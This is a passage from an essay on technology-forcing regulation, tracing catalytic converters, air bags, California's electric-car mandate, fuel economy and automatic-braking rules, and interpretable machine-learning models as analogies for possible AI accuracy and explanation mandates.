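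Nitrogen oxides were harder to control. Carmakers reduced them by feeding some exhaust back into the cylinders and by delaying the spark, but both methods wasted fuel and made cars slower to respond. Tighter limits would make these side effects worse.

Chemists had known for years that a catalyst containing rhodium as well as platinum could also break down nitrogen oxides. Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide have to gain oxygen to become harmless, while nitrogen oxides have to lose it. A three-way converter does both at once, but only if the engine burns air and fuel in a ratio close to 14.5 to 1 by weight. The converter stops removing most of the nitrogen oxides if the mixture has slightly too much air, and leaves hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide behind if it has slightly too much fuel.

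An ordinary carburettor could not keep the mixture that steady, so engineers built a feedback loop:

1. A sensor in the exhaust measures how much oxygen is left after combustion.
2. A small computer works out from this whether the engine is getting too much fuel or too little.
3. The computer adjusts the fuel injection, or an electronically controlled carburettor, and the sensor measures the result.

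The converter now worked only if the engine ran in a particular way, so engineers had to redesign the engine's fuel supply and controls. Bosch supplied the sensor and the fuel injection, Engelhard supplied the catalyst, and Volvo and Saab put the system on their cars. Dexter attributes the two Swedish companies' interest to rising labour costs and a strong krona, which hurt their American sales and pushed them to compete on technology.

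In June 1976 California published test results for four Volvos. Adjusted for 50,000 miles of wear, their nitrogen oxide emissions averaged less than half the 0.4-gram limit that American carmakers were telling Congress they could not meet. The cars also used less fuel than Volvo's models for the other 49 states, because they no longer needed the recirculated exhaust and the delayed spark. American carmakers objected that California's test was easier than the EPA's, that the sensor lasted only 15,000 miles, that rhodium was scarce, and that the system needed expensive fuel injection and might not suit larger engines. Some of these objections were fair, but companies overcame several of them within a few years. Ford and GM, for example, used an electronic carburettor instead of fuel injection. In early 1975 a GM vice president had called the three-way system "a theoretical possibility", but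 by the start of 1978 GM planned to put it on all its 1981 cars.

Electronic control then spread well beyond the converter. Johnson describes how engineers in the 1980s and 1990s used computers to optimise combustion, until the car became "a computer with an engine and wheels". She says nobody in the 1970s foresaw this, but at least one engineer, Myers, foresaw part of it. *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* describes a 1970 address by Myers, who presented himself as a spokesman for the industry and supported the Act. He expected strict standards to make engineers rethink combustion as well as capture exhaust gases.

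Whether this counts as a redesign depends on which parts are considered the core of the engine. The cylinders and pistons remained recognisably the same as in 1965, but the equipment that controls how much fuel the engine burns was new. The oxidation converter resembles a filter that checks a chatbot's finished answers. The three-way system is more like a checker that works only if developers also change how the model produces its answers. The car industry adopted the oxidation converter because of the early limits, and moved to the three-way system because tighter limits made the oxidation converter's side effects unacceptable.

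### The engine that needed no converter

Honda reduced emissions by changing the combustion chamber. In its CVCC (compound vortex controlled combustion) engine, a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture near the spark plug ignites easily and then lights a much leaner mixture in the rest of the cylinder. The fuel burns more completely, so less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel reach the exhaust. In December 1972, while American carmakers were fighting in court for a delay, the EPA certified that a four-cylinder CVCC engine met the original 1975 limits without a catalytic converter. Ford and Chrysler bought licences to build it.

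This engine was the kind of new design that supporters of technology forcing hope for, and it was ready early. Ruckelshaus agreed that it could meet the 1975 limits, as could rotary and light diesel engines. But he found that the industry could not switch engines in time for more than a fraction of the roughly ten million cars Americans would buy that year. He hoped that buyers in California, where Honda sold many of its cars, would test the new engine early and that the market would shift to it if it proved better.

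By 1978, Honda and Chrysler were each still the only company using their own engine design. Honda's engine burned fuel so well that it could not meet the strictest nitrogen oxide limits without add-ons that might have severely reduced its performance. Chrysler had the same problem with its "lean-burn" engine, which used electronic spark control to run on about 18 parts air to one part fuel. Chrysler had planned to put it in 200,000 cars for 1976 but cut that number to 65,000. The three-way converter could handle all three pollutants and worked with the engines that companies already knew how to make.

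The Act worked against the new engine in two ways. Its short deadline favoured a device that companies could attach to existing engines, and its nitrogen oxide limit favoured the converter once the converter could treat that gas too. Dexter asked in 1979 whether the converter's success would hold back designs that might eventually prove better, but did not answer. A legislature that sets several limits for AI, such as limits on false answers and on refusals to answer, could likewise eliminate a design that does very well on one but misses another.

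### What the patents show

The history suggests that the limits caused the inventions, but carmakers might have invented the same things anyway. Lee and colleagues looked for statistical evidence in US patents. They searched the patent office's database by patent class and with combinations of seven keywords, such as "catalysts" and "exhausts", then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results. They found 2,098 successful applications by firms for emission-control technology between 1970 and 1998. Suppliers filed 1,153 (about 55%) and carmakers 954 (about 45%), though these counts add up to nine more than the total. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade to fewer than 50 a year, and rose again from the late 1980s.

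To measure how strict the rules were, they used official estimates of what the emission equipment cost per car. The full 90% cut cost about $746, and the limits that began in 1994 added about $97. They divided the years into seven periods and fitted a negative binomial model, which suits counts that vary widely. In simplified form:

expected patents = exp(*a* + *b* × *cost* + other factors)

Here *cost* is the cost of the equipment one year earlier, and *a* and *b* can differ between periods. A positive *b* means that higher costs went with more patents. The other factors include the total number of car patents, to allow for a general rise in invention. These are the estimates of *b* for the three most informative periods, with standard errors in brackets:

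| Period | All firms | Carmakers | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–73 | 0.061 (0.014) | 0.078 (0.023) | 0.056 (0.013) |
| 1978–81 | −0.009 (0.004) | −0.014 (0.006) | −0.006 (0.004) |
| 1990–93 | 0.003 (0.001) | 0.004 (0.001) | 0.002 (0.001) |

The estimates in the first and last rows, which cover the years around the strict Acts of 1970 and 1990, are positive and statistically significant for both groups. Most estimates for the other periods are indistinguishable from zero. The negative estimates for 1978–81 follow the 1977 postponement, though Lee and colleagues also suggest that the industry may already have developed the three-way converter by then. They conclude that strict limits encouraged invention. The journal version, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), also reports that both carmakers and suppliers innovated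 under the rules.

The timing is stronger evidence than the coefficients. The 2007 paper assumes that equipment costs stayed flat from 1970 to 1972 and again from 1984 until 1994. Cost barely changed in either period with positive results, so the estimates probably reflect little more than the many patents companies filed in those years.

A companion paper in *Innovation and Technology Policy* (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007) shows how much the result depends on the statistical model. It estimates a single effect of cost for the whole period from 1968 to 1998 and finds none (−0.085, with a standard error of 0.088). Lee, Hounshell and Veloso attribute this to averaging in the 1980s, when Congress set no stricter limits. They add that patenting was unusually high from 1971 to 1979 and from 1990 to 1997, even after they allow for costs and for car patents in general. This defence is reasonable,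 but a comparison between years also picks up everything else that changed, including the oil shocks and the fuel-economy law of 1975. All the firms sold to the same regulated market, so there is no group of similar firms without limits to compare them with.

In the companion paper, with the same adjustments, the firms' patenting on catalysts peaked in 1973, two years before oxidation converters reached most cars. Their patenting on electronic control peaked in 1976, shortly before the three-way converter arrived. This timing closely fits the engineering history, so the limits probably had some influence on what the firms invented.

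Patents are a rough measure of invention, because companies keep some inventions secret and many patents are worth little. Patent counts can't show whether companies took the money for emissions research from other projects, or how clean the cars were. They can also miss which companies contributed most. After allowing for foreign patents, Lee and colleagues find that American firms became relatively more inventive in the early 1970s, but the three-way system first reached American drivers on Swedish cars with a German sensor.

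### Scrubbers and spray cans

Something similar happened at power stations. A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from chimney gases, and Johnson reports that commercially viable scrubbers that removed around 90% of it appeared in about 1980, after federal clean-air rules had created a demand for them. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found that regulation, and even the expectation of it, stimulated invention more than public research spending did. It also found that the strictness of the rules helped to decide which technical path the industry took. The industry adopted scrubbers, which are an add-on because they clean the gas after the coal has burned.

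Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that once propelled hairspray and deodorant, damage the ozone layer. American regulators banned them from aerosols, and the Montreal Protocol later restricted them internationally. Lee and colleagues describe how companies responded with other propellants and with new pump sprays that cost less than the cans they replaced.

The CFC ban and the sulphur rules support an accuracy mandate less than they seem to. The CFC ban prohibited a particular substance, which makes it a design standard. Lee and colleagues note that the sulphur rules in practice meant using scrubbers. Of the three successes, only the car limits left the choice of technology largely open, and even there Ruckelshaus steered the industry towards converters. People also retell successes more often than failures, and the same carmakers delayed air bags until the late 1980s.

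### What the car regulators had to work with

The EPA could measure the emissions it regulated. A technician ran a car through a fixed driving cycle while instruments recorded its emissions in grams per mile. Engelhard and Ford argued about which fuel made a fair test, and some carmakers later cheated, but nobody needed an expert to judge each result, whereas a regulator would often need one to judge a chatbot's legal or medical answers.

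Engineers could also name the three pollutants, explain how an engine produced each one, and write down the reactions that would make it harmless. AI developers have no equally settled theory of what to change inside a large neural network to make it wrong 90% less often.

The 1970 Act forced carmakers to adopt a technology that already existed in prototype. Researchers had been testing converters on car exhaust since the 1950s, and California had certified three of them in 1964. The industry still had to make converters last 50,000 miles and build millions a year, but that was more predictable than inventing them. Engelhard and its competitors, which sold catalysts and had no engine business to protect, could tell regulators how far the technology had come. Conditions may be similar for some narrow AI tasks. If a hybrid system already made far fewer mistakes than a neural network at, say,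 calculating tax, and its developer was willing to say so at a hearing, a legislature could set a limit that only the hybrid met. For open-ended questions, there may be no such system, and a legislature that set a strict limit anyway would run the risk that nobody invented one before the deadline.

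## Why did other car mandates stall?

The carmakers that eventually adopted the three-way converter faced other mandates. Regulators told them to protect passengers who wore no seat belt, to sell electric cars, to make cars that burn less fuel and, in 2024, to build cars that brake automatically. The agencies in charge of the air bag, electric car and braking rules could postpone their own deadlines, so carmakers had a reason to wait and lobby. The fuel economy standards did raise fuel economy, but companies could comply by giving up engine power, or pay a modest fine, without developing anything new.

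### Air bags

By 1970 most American cars had seat belts, but only 25–30% of motorists wore them. The new National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore required "passive" protection, which works even if the occupant does nothing. According to Lee and colleagues, front seats had to have it by July 1973 and all seats by July 1974. In the test, a car hit a barrier at up to 30 miles per hour, and the dummy inside had to avoid specified injuries. The rule was formally a performance standard, but the transportation secretary, John Volpe, had made it clear that he expected air bags.

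Ford preferred a cheaper device to air bags, the interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled their belts. NHTSA accepted it as an alternative in October 1971. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred the agency from requiring it. GM put air bags in 1,000 Chevrolets for a trial and ordered sensors for 100,000 cars, but sold only about 10,000 with air bags between 1974 and 1976. It then joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule.

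NHTSA's crash test also caused trouble, which the EPA avoided when it measured tailpipe emissions. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court agreed that NHTSA could force the development of new technology. But it sent the rule back because it found the agency's description of the test dummy too loose to give repeatable results.

A revised rule, due to start with 1982 models, failed because companies chose the cheapest design that passed. NHTSA had expected air bags in about 60% of new cars. By 1981, according to the Supreme Court's *State Farm* decision (1983), carmakers planned to put automatic seat belts in about 99% of them instead, and people could detach most of these belts. NHTSA concluded that the rule would save few lives and cancelled it. The Court held that the agency should first have considered requiring air bags outright, and the Department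 of Transportation reinstated a passive-restraint rule in 1984. Chrysler made air bags standard in its American-built cars in 1988.

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compared this history with that of the catalytic converter. They concluded that politics and the regulatory process explained the different outcomes, rather than the complexity and cost of the devices. As Lee and colleagues summarise the argument, the EPA was more credible because it needed an Act of Congress to postpone its deadlines, while NHTSA could postpone its own. This slightly overstates the contrast, since the EPA also granted delays, but those were short and came with interim limits, whereas NHTSA repeatedly rewrote its whole rule.

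Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a black box. Air bags reached a few cars in 1973 and converters reached most cars in 1975, but a product launch reveals little about how hard a device is to perfect, especially when carmakers and suppliers have to develop it together. NHTSA later supported this objection when it acknowledged in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that early air bags inflated with a fixed force that could injure people, and that they needed this force to meet the original standard. Enforcing the 1973 deadline would have put that hazard into millions of cars, though it might also have given companies a reason to fix the problem sooner.

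The patent record doesn't settle the dispute. Lee and colleagues used the same method as for emissions and found 6,357 patents on car safety between 1968 and 1998. Safety patents rose with the previous year's cost of safety equipment, while the same model showed no such link for emission control. The link held for air bags but not for seat belts. They take this as evidence against an earlier view that customers, rather than regulators, brought air bags back in the late 1980s. But their cost figures include air bags, so the figures rise whenever carmakers fit air bags, even in response to customer demand. Patent counts also don't measure how difficult a technology is. Even if the rule prompted the inventions, air bags took nearly 20 years to become compulsory.

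### California's electric-car quotas

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) adopted its zero-emission vehicle mandate in September 1990. For carmakers that sold at least 35,000 vehicles a year, zero-emission vehicles had to be 2% of car and light-truck sales in 1998, 5% in 2001, and 10% from 2003 (Eisler, 2021, *Public Policy, Industrial Innovation, and the Zero-Emission Vehicle*). The rule didn't specify a technology, but only battery cars could meet it at the time.

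CARB had based its earlier limits on what catalyst suppliers thought carmakers could achieve in three to five years. Its main evidence that the mandate was feasible seems to have been the Impact, an electric concept car that GM had shown that January. The only board member to vote against the mandate pointed out that the Impact's battery would wear out long before its motor, so an owner might have to buy several batteries over the life of the car.

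According to Eisler, GM responded by taking control of the technology that could have made the mandate work. The Ovonic Battery Company dominated the patents on nickel-metal hydride batteries, the best rechargeable kind of the day. In January 1994 an Impact with an Ovonic battery ran more than 200 miles on one charge. GM then formed a joint venture with Ovonic, took 60% of it, and kept control of manufacturing. Drawing on the private papers of Ovonic's founder and a former GM chief executive, Eisler argues that GM meant to build a few sophisticated, expensive electric cars to persuade regulators that the battery problem was intractable. This account of GM's motives is an inference, because most of the people involved are dead and GM has said little. Since Ovonic depended on a venture that GM controlled, it was less free to contradict its customer before regulators than Engelhard, a catalyst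 maker, had been at the emission hearings.

Carmakers also built "compliance cars", petrol models converted to batteries and sold at a loss to fill their quotas. Toyota converted its RAV4 while also developing the Prius, a petrol-electric hybrid that it put into production in December 1997. The Prius had a petrol engine, so it was not a zero-emission vehicle. Eisler thinks Toyota designed it partly to get around the battery problem and Ovonic's patents.

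CARB weakened its mandate in stages. In March 1996 it dropped the quotas for the years before 2003 and kept only the 10% requirement. Later revisions gave partial credit for hybrids and very clean petrol cars. Carmakers also promised hydrogen fuel-cell cars in exchange for smaller quotas and later deadlines.

Louise Bedsworth and Margaret Taylor judged the mandate's results disappointing in a 2007 study for the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC). They found that it had done little to make batteries cheaper or better. Regulators had overestimated how soon battery cars would be ready for the market, and their revisions then left companies unsure how much demand to expect, which may have slowed innovation further. Bedsworth and Taylor recommended technology-neutral rules. But the wording of CARB's rule was already neutral, and its limit of zero emissions left companies with one option.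 An AI law that allowed no false answers would risk limiting companies in the same way.

*The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (2008) notes that some people considered the policy a failure while others credited it with starting a revolution in clean cars. The second view has since become more common, and Eisler reports that the mandate often gets credit for the electric cars that appeared from around 2010. Lee and colleagues also credit it with encouraging hybrids. But the new electric cars mostly ran on lithium-ion batteries, which companies had first developed for portable electronics. The mandate probably helped mainly by guaranteeing a market, including rivals' demand for the credits that Tesla sold. That effect is hard to separate from those of subsidies and foreign policy, and it came more than a decade after the original deadline.

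California needs a federal waiver to enforce its own vehicle limits. In June 2025 President Trump signed a congressional resolution revoking the waiver for the latest version of the mandate, which would by 2035 end sales of new cars that run only on petrol. California and other states sued the same day. Unless the courts restore the waiver, California cannot enforce that version.

### Fuel economy standards

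Since 1975 federal law has set a minimum average fuel economy for each company's new cars, a standard often called technology-forcing. In *Do Automotive Fuel Economy Standards Increase Rates of Technology Change?*, MacKenzie (2012) points out that a company can also raise its average by making cars smaller, lighter or slower, so a rise in miles per gallon does not prove that the technology has improved.

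To separate the two, he first estimated, for the cars in each company's fleet in each year:

ln(*mpg*) = *T* + *b*₁ ln(*weight*) + *b*₂ ln(*power*) + other features

Here *T* is the level of technology, meaning the fuel economy a company's engineers achieve for a given weight and power. If the company just fits a weaker engine, *mpg* goes up but *T* stays the same. MacKenzie then tested whether *T* grew faster in fleets further below the next year's standard. His data covered 29 fleets between 1978 and 2008.

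On average, technology improved enough each year to raise fuel economy by 1.7% if weight and power had stayed the same. MacKenzie found little or no sign that it improved faster under a tighter standard. A few estimates were statistically significant, including one for the three Detroit companies, but they lost significance when he changed the details of the model. Measuring progress over three years instead of one made no difference.

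The test was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. In one of the fuller versions of the model, fleets that had to improve gained an extra 0.4 percentage points of technical progress a year for each mpg they were short. The standard error implies a 95% range of about −1.0 to +1.8 points, and the upper end would double the average pace of progress. MacKenzie also warns that his method cannot detect the effect of a standard that pushed the whole industry forward at once, because it compares companies within the same year. The paper also appears to contain some slips. The formula that identifies fleets needing to improve has its inequality sign reversed, and one table gives the same standard error for all six estimates in a column.

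The result is still believable because of how the standards were designed. At least sometimes, NHTSA set them at a level that would not overburden the least capable manufacturer, which is almost the opposite of technology forcing. The fines were low compared with the cost of better technology. MacKenzie cites research showing that European companies routinely paid them, while Asian companies routinely beat the standard and could ignore it. After 1989, the standard for cars stayed at 27.5 mpg for the rest of the period MacKenzie studied. At 1.7% a year, a car that managed 27.5 mpg in 1989 could have reached about 38 mpg by 2008 with the same weight and power. Companies could instead use that progress to make cars heavier and faster, and the economist Christopher Knittel showed in 2011 that they used much of it this way.

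When the standards did bind, they seem to have reversed the trade. An earlier study MacKenzie cites found that they did more than petrol prices to raise fuel economy during their first 12 years. MacKenzie suggests that standards may change the direction of technical progress but not its speed, so that carmakers gave up some acceleration to get more miles per gallon. AI developers can make similar trades. A chatbot that declines more questions will make fewer false statements, even if its model has not improved.

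The federal government has since weakened the standards. Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* describes the remaining standards as seemingly inconsequential, with no penalties, and reports that environmental groups are preparing to challenge them.

### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent crash, and brakes if the driver doesn't. Its software must recognise a car or a pedestrian, so a rule about how well the system works is close to an accuracy mandate for AI. Congress ordered such a rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024. The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

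eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* gives the current text. The system must work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h (6 and 90 mph) when a crash with the vehicle ahead is imminent, and between 10 and 73 km/h (6 and 45 mph) for pedestrians. On the test track, the car must not touch the target at all. These are the tests with a vehicle ahead:

| Vehicle ahead | Test speed if the driver doesn't brake | Test speed if the driver brakes |
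|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Braking, from 12–40 m ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

The pedestrian tests use mannequins, in daylight and in the dark. In the dark tests, ambient light on the track must be no more than 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, and the car must pass with its low beams and again with its high beams. NHTSA included the dark tests because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

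Most new cars already had a weaker system. In 2016, 20 carmakers voluntarily promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) to fit automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have done so, even on heavy pickups and vans. But a system could qualify if it slowed the car by only 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph.

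Higher speeds make the task much harder. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. Under hard braking of 0.9 g, that is 7 metres from 40 km/h and 28 metres from 80 km/h. To avoid a stopped car at 80 km/h, the system must start braking at least 1.3 seconds before the crash would happen, twice as early as at 40 km/h. Carmakers argued that such early decisions would cause false alarms. The system might brake for a pedestrian who then steps back, or for a car that then turns off the road, and the driver behind might not stop in time.

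NHTSA said it was speculative to predict more false braking, because nobody had data showing that it would increase. But NHTSA had no data showing that it wouldn't, and its estimate of benefits assumed that the rate of false braking would stay the same. The standard has many tests for failing to brake and only two for braking without cause. It resembles Virginia's rule on facial recognition, which limits missed matches but not false ones. NHTSA planned to deal with false braking through recalls, after the cars were on the road.

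The carmakers also wanted NHTSA to allow some failures, for example by letting a car pass if it succeeded in five runs out of seven. Under that rule, a car that collided with the target in one run out of ten would still pass about 97% of the time. If it had to succeed in 20 runs out of 20, it would pass only about 12% of the time. NHTSA rejected the proposal. It also refused to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, because it considered hitting a person unacceptable at any speed, although it estimated that allowing this would reduce the rule's benefits for pedestrians by only 4.9%.

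NHTSA acknowledged that the rule was technology-forcing but thought carmakers could comply by 2029. In its 2023 tests, one fairly cheap car avoided contact in every run except three of the five behind a braking vehicle, and in those three it hit the target at about 5 km/h or less. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that one of the five cars NHTSA tested, a Toyota Corolla Hybrid, passed every pedestrian test at the maximum required speed, while the other four each failed at least one night test with low beams.

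The industry's trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued over the federal automatic emergency braking standard in January 2025. In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), the Alliance calls the standard "practically impossible with available technology" and prefers Europe's, which lets a system reduce the severity of a crash instead of always preventing it. The new Trump administration asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the rule. The case was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026).

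On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031 to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. The proposal is open for public comment and the 2029 deadline remains law for now, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the extension sound final. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models still struggled at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking, a question it had set aside in 2024.

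Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, partly because 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. That figure includes weaker systems, so it doesn't show that carmakers could meet the new standard. A better argument is that carmakers improve their systems quickly when a test affects sales. The insurance institute publishes safety ratings that car buyers use, and introduced a tougher braking test in 2024. Between the 2023 and 2024 model years, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target at 70 km/h in every run of the institute's tests rose from 10% to 56%.

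Gerard and Lave's explanation of the air bag delay fits this case well. Congress required a braking rule but let the Department of Transportation choose how strict it would be and when it would start, so a new administration could propose a later date without a new law. Carmakers that expected this had little reason to hurry, and their slow progress then became the agency's reason for the delay. Meeting the rule may also be harder than NHTSA thought in 2024, and we can't tell from the test results of 2025 models how much each cause contributed.

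So far there is little sign that the rule has changed how carmakers build these systems. Suppliers can offer an alternative that combines radar and an ordinary camera with a thermal camera, which detects a pedestrian's body heat in the dark. VSI Labs, a research firm, has tested such a system. But the Corolla passed the night tests without a thermal camera, so other carmakers may be able to comply by refining the software and sensors they already use.

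## Do rules requiring explanations lead to interpretable models?

An accuracy limit gives a company no reason to replace its black box with an equally accurate interpretable model. A duty to explain decisions might give it one, because the company can read the explanation directly from an interpretable model. American lenders have had such a duty since the 1970s. It seems to have influenced how they build models, but it lets them choose the model, and they can now calculate reasons for refusing a loan even from a model that nobody can follow.

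Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes that an interpretable model can match would regulate the choice of model directly. Selling such a black box could count as false advertising. Because developers would lose their licence fees, she suggests paying them a lump sum and releasing the finished model to the public. She thinks the ban could stop companies selling models that predict re-arrest, and possibly some credit scores. But she warns that a ban that is too broad could discourage companies from working in fields where machine learning would help.

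Rudin's second, weaker proposal would let companies keep their black boxes if they reported how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Companies would then have to try those methods, and a court or hospital could see how much accuracy the black box added. She thinks this might have much the same effect as the ban. Both proposals assume that accurate interpretable models often exist.

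### A rule list as accurate as COMPAS

The three-rule list for predicting re-arrest looks like something a judge might jot down. In fact an algorithm called CORELS found it in the Broward County data by minimising this total:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the accuracy the developer will give up to make the list one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The figures below are invented.

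| Rules in the list | Training errors | Total if λ = 0.01 | Total if λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.39 | 0.381 |
| 3 | 34% | 0.37 | 0.343 |
| 20 | 32% | 0.52 | 0.340 |

A developer who sets λ to 0.01 gets the three-rule list. Lowering λ to 0.001 gives 20 rules, which make slightly fewer mistakes but are much harder to keep in mind.

There are far too many possible lists for a laptop to check them all. CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them unchecked, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute. It also proves that no other list of the same kind has a lower total. Older methods, which add one rule at a time, offer no such proof, so when they produce a poor list, nobody can tell whether no good short list exists or the method missed it. The proof would matter under Rudin's ban, because a company would defend its black box by arguing that no good short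 list exists.

Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. Rudin notes that if staff mistype 1% of the entries for the secret COMPAS score, more than half of all surveys will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73%. For a list that needs only age, sex and prior offences, it is about 3%. An accuracy mandate based on tests with clean data would not reflect this advantage, while one based on accuracy in real courtrooms might favour the short list.

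COMPAS also shows how an explanation can predict a black box's answers well and still give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated the COMPAS scores. This model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history.

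### Why simple models often do as well

One good example from Florida doesn't show that such models are common. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a mathematical reason to expect them. They consider all the models in some family that fit a dataset nearly as well as the best one does:

Rashomon set = all models *f* with *L(f)* ≤ *L(f\*)* + θ

*L* is the error on the training data, *f\** is the best model in the family, and θ is a small margin. If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in the family that is wrong at most 31% of the time. It is named after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime.

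A few thousand court records are too few to determine one correct model, so the set of models with nearly the same accuracy is often large. If that set is also varied, it probably includes some models that simpler ones can closely imitate, and those simpler models will be accurate too. But Semenova and colleagues' proof that a simpler accurate model exists depends on certain assumptions, and finding one can be harder than training a black box.

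They also tested the idea on 52 public datasets, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomial formulas of increasing complexity. On every dataset, the error fell as the models grew, up to a certain size. Beyond that size, it stayed roughly constant, while accurate models became a smaller share of all the possible ones. But these tests compared small trees and formulas with larger ones, so they don't show how either would do against a neural network on photographs or text.

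It takes little work to guess whether a simple model is worth looking for. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several standard methods, such as neural networks, boosted trees and logistic regression, on the same data. If they all score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model may do as well. A regulator could run this check before asking a company to justify using a black box.

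### Where simple models fall behind

Most of the evidence in favour of simple models comes from tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns. Even on this data, simple models don't always match the accuracy of opaque ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were slightly more accurate than decision trees and rule lists. It also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The policy study only partly supports Rudin, because it also found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

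The size of the gap depends heavily on the dataset and on which interpretable model a researcher tries. *XNNTab* (2025) compares black boxes with interpretable models on seven tabular datasets, four of which are in the table. The scores are F-scores averaged over the categories, and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset label | Best black box | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
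| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |

Logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each factor, nearly matched the best black box on CR but performed badly on the other three. On five of the seven datasets, either logistic regression or a decision tree came within about four points (0.04) of the best black box. The gap was about ten points on CO and 19 on GE, though the new model, XNNTab, nearly closed the gap on GE. XNNTab is a neural network that its designers class as fully interpretable, but a judge could hardly work through it by hand, as they could with the three-rule list.

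The strongest black boxes for tabular data are often boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that boosted trees generally beat deep neural networks on tabular data, and that additive models remain competitive with neural networks, especially on small datasets. An additive model gives each factor its own curve and sums the results, so a person can inspect the curves one at a time.

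A company can't always tell in advance which interpretable method will suit its problem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 such methods on 216 tabular datasets. The ranking of methods was fairly predictable when the task was to predict a quantity, and additive models called explainable boosting machines were among the best. It was less predictable when the task was to sort cases into categories, which is what courts and lenders mostly need. Methods that looked for very short models took much longer to train.

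A comparison on a fixed dataset can understate the value of an interpretable model. In Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid, readable models helped her team find false assumptions and faults in the data. After the team corrected these, the most accurate models were simple ones. An accuracy mandate could indirectly encourage interpretable models if developers found them easier to debug.

A short list of rules about individual pixels would be useless for identifying what is in a photograph. Rudin describes a "prototype" network that instead compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. It might identify a clay-coloured sparrow by matching the head, throat and feathers to those in training pictures and adding up the similarities. The network actually uses these matches to reach its answer, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary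 networks they are based on. They are less interpretable than a rule list, because a birdwatcher can see which parts the network matched but not how it calculated that two throats were similar.

No interpretable model writes text as well as a large language model. Researchers instead try to work out what happens inside existing models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that this work has had limited practical effect so far. It cites a benchmark in which rewording the instructions or training the model further often controlled its behaviour better than methods based on its inner workings. Rudin's ban would therefore apply mainly to decisions based on tables of data, such as lending decisions.

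### Reasons for refusing a loan

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an American lender that turns down an applicant must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and must include every factor that was a main reason. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without further explanation. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

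A scorecard makes this easy. It awards points for each factor and approves anyone whose total is high enough. The commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points with the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. In this invented example, the lender uses the average for all applicants:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
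| Missed payments | 10 | 45 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Debt compared with income | 35 | 40 | 5 |

The lender would list missed payments first and length of credit history second. A boosted-tree model has no points column, because the effect of a missed payment can depend on every other entry in the application. The duty to give reasons therefore made scorecards more convenient than such models. The duty can't have created scorecards, since lenders were using them before the Act. Scorecards were also cheap to run.

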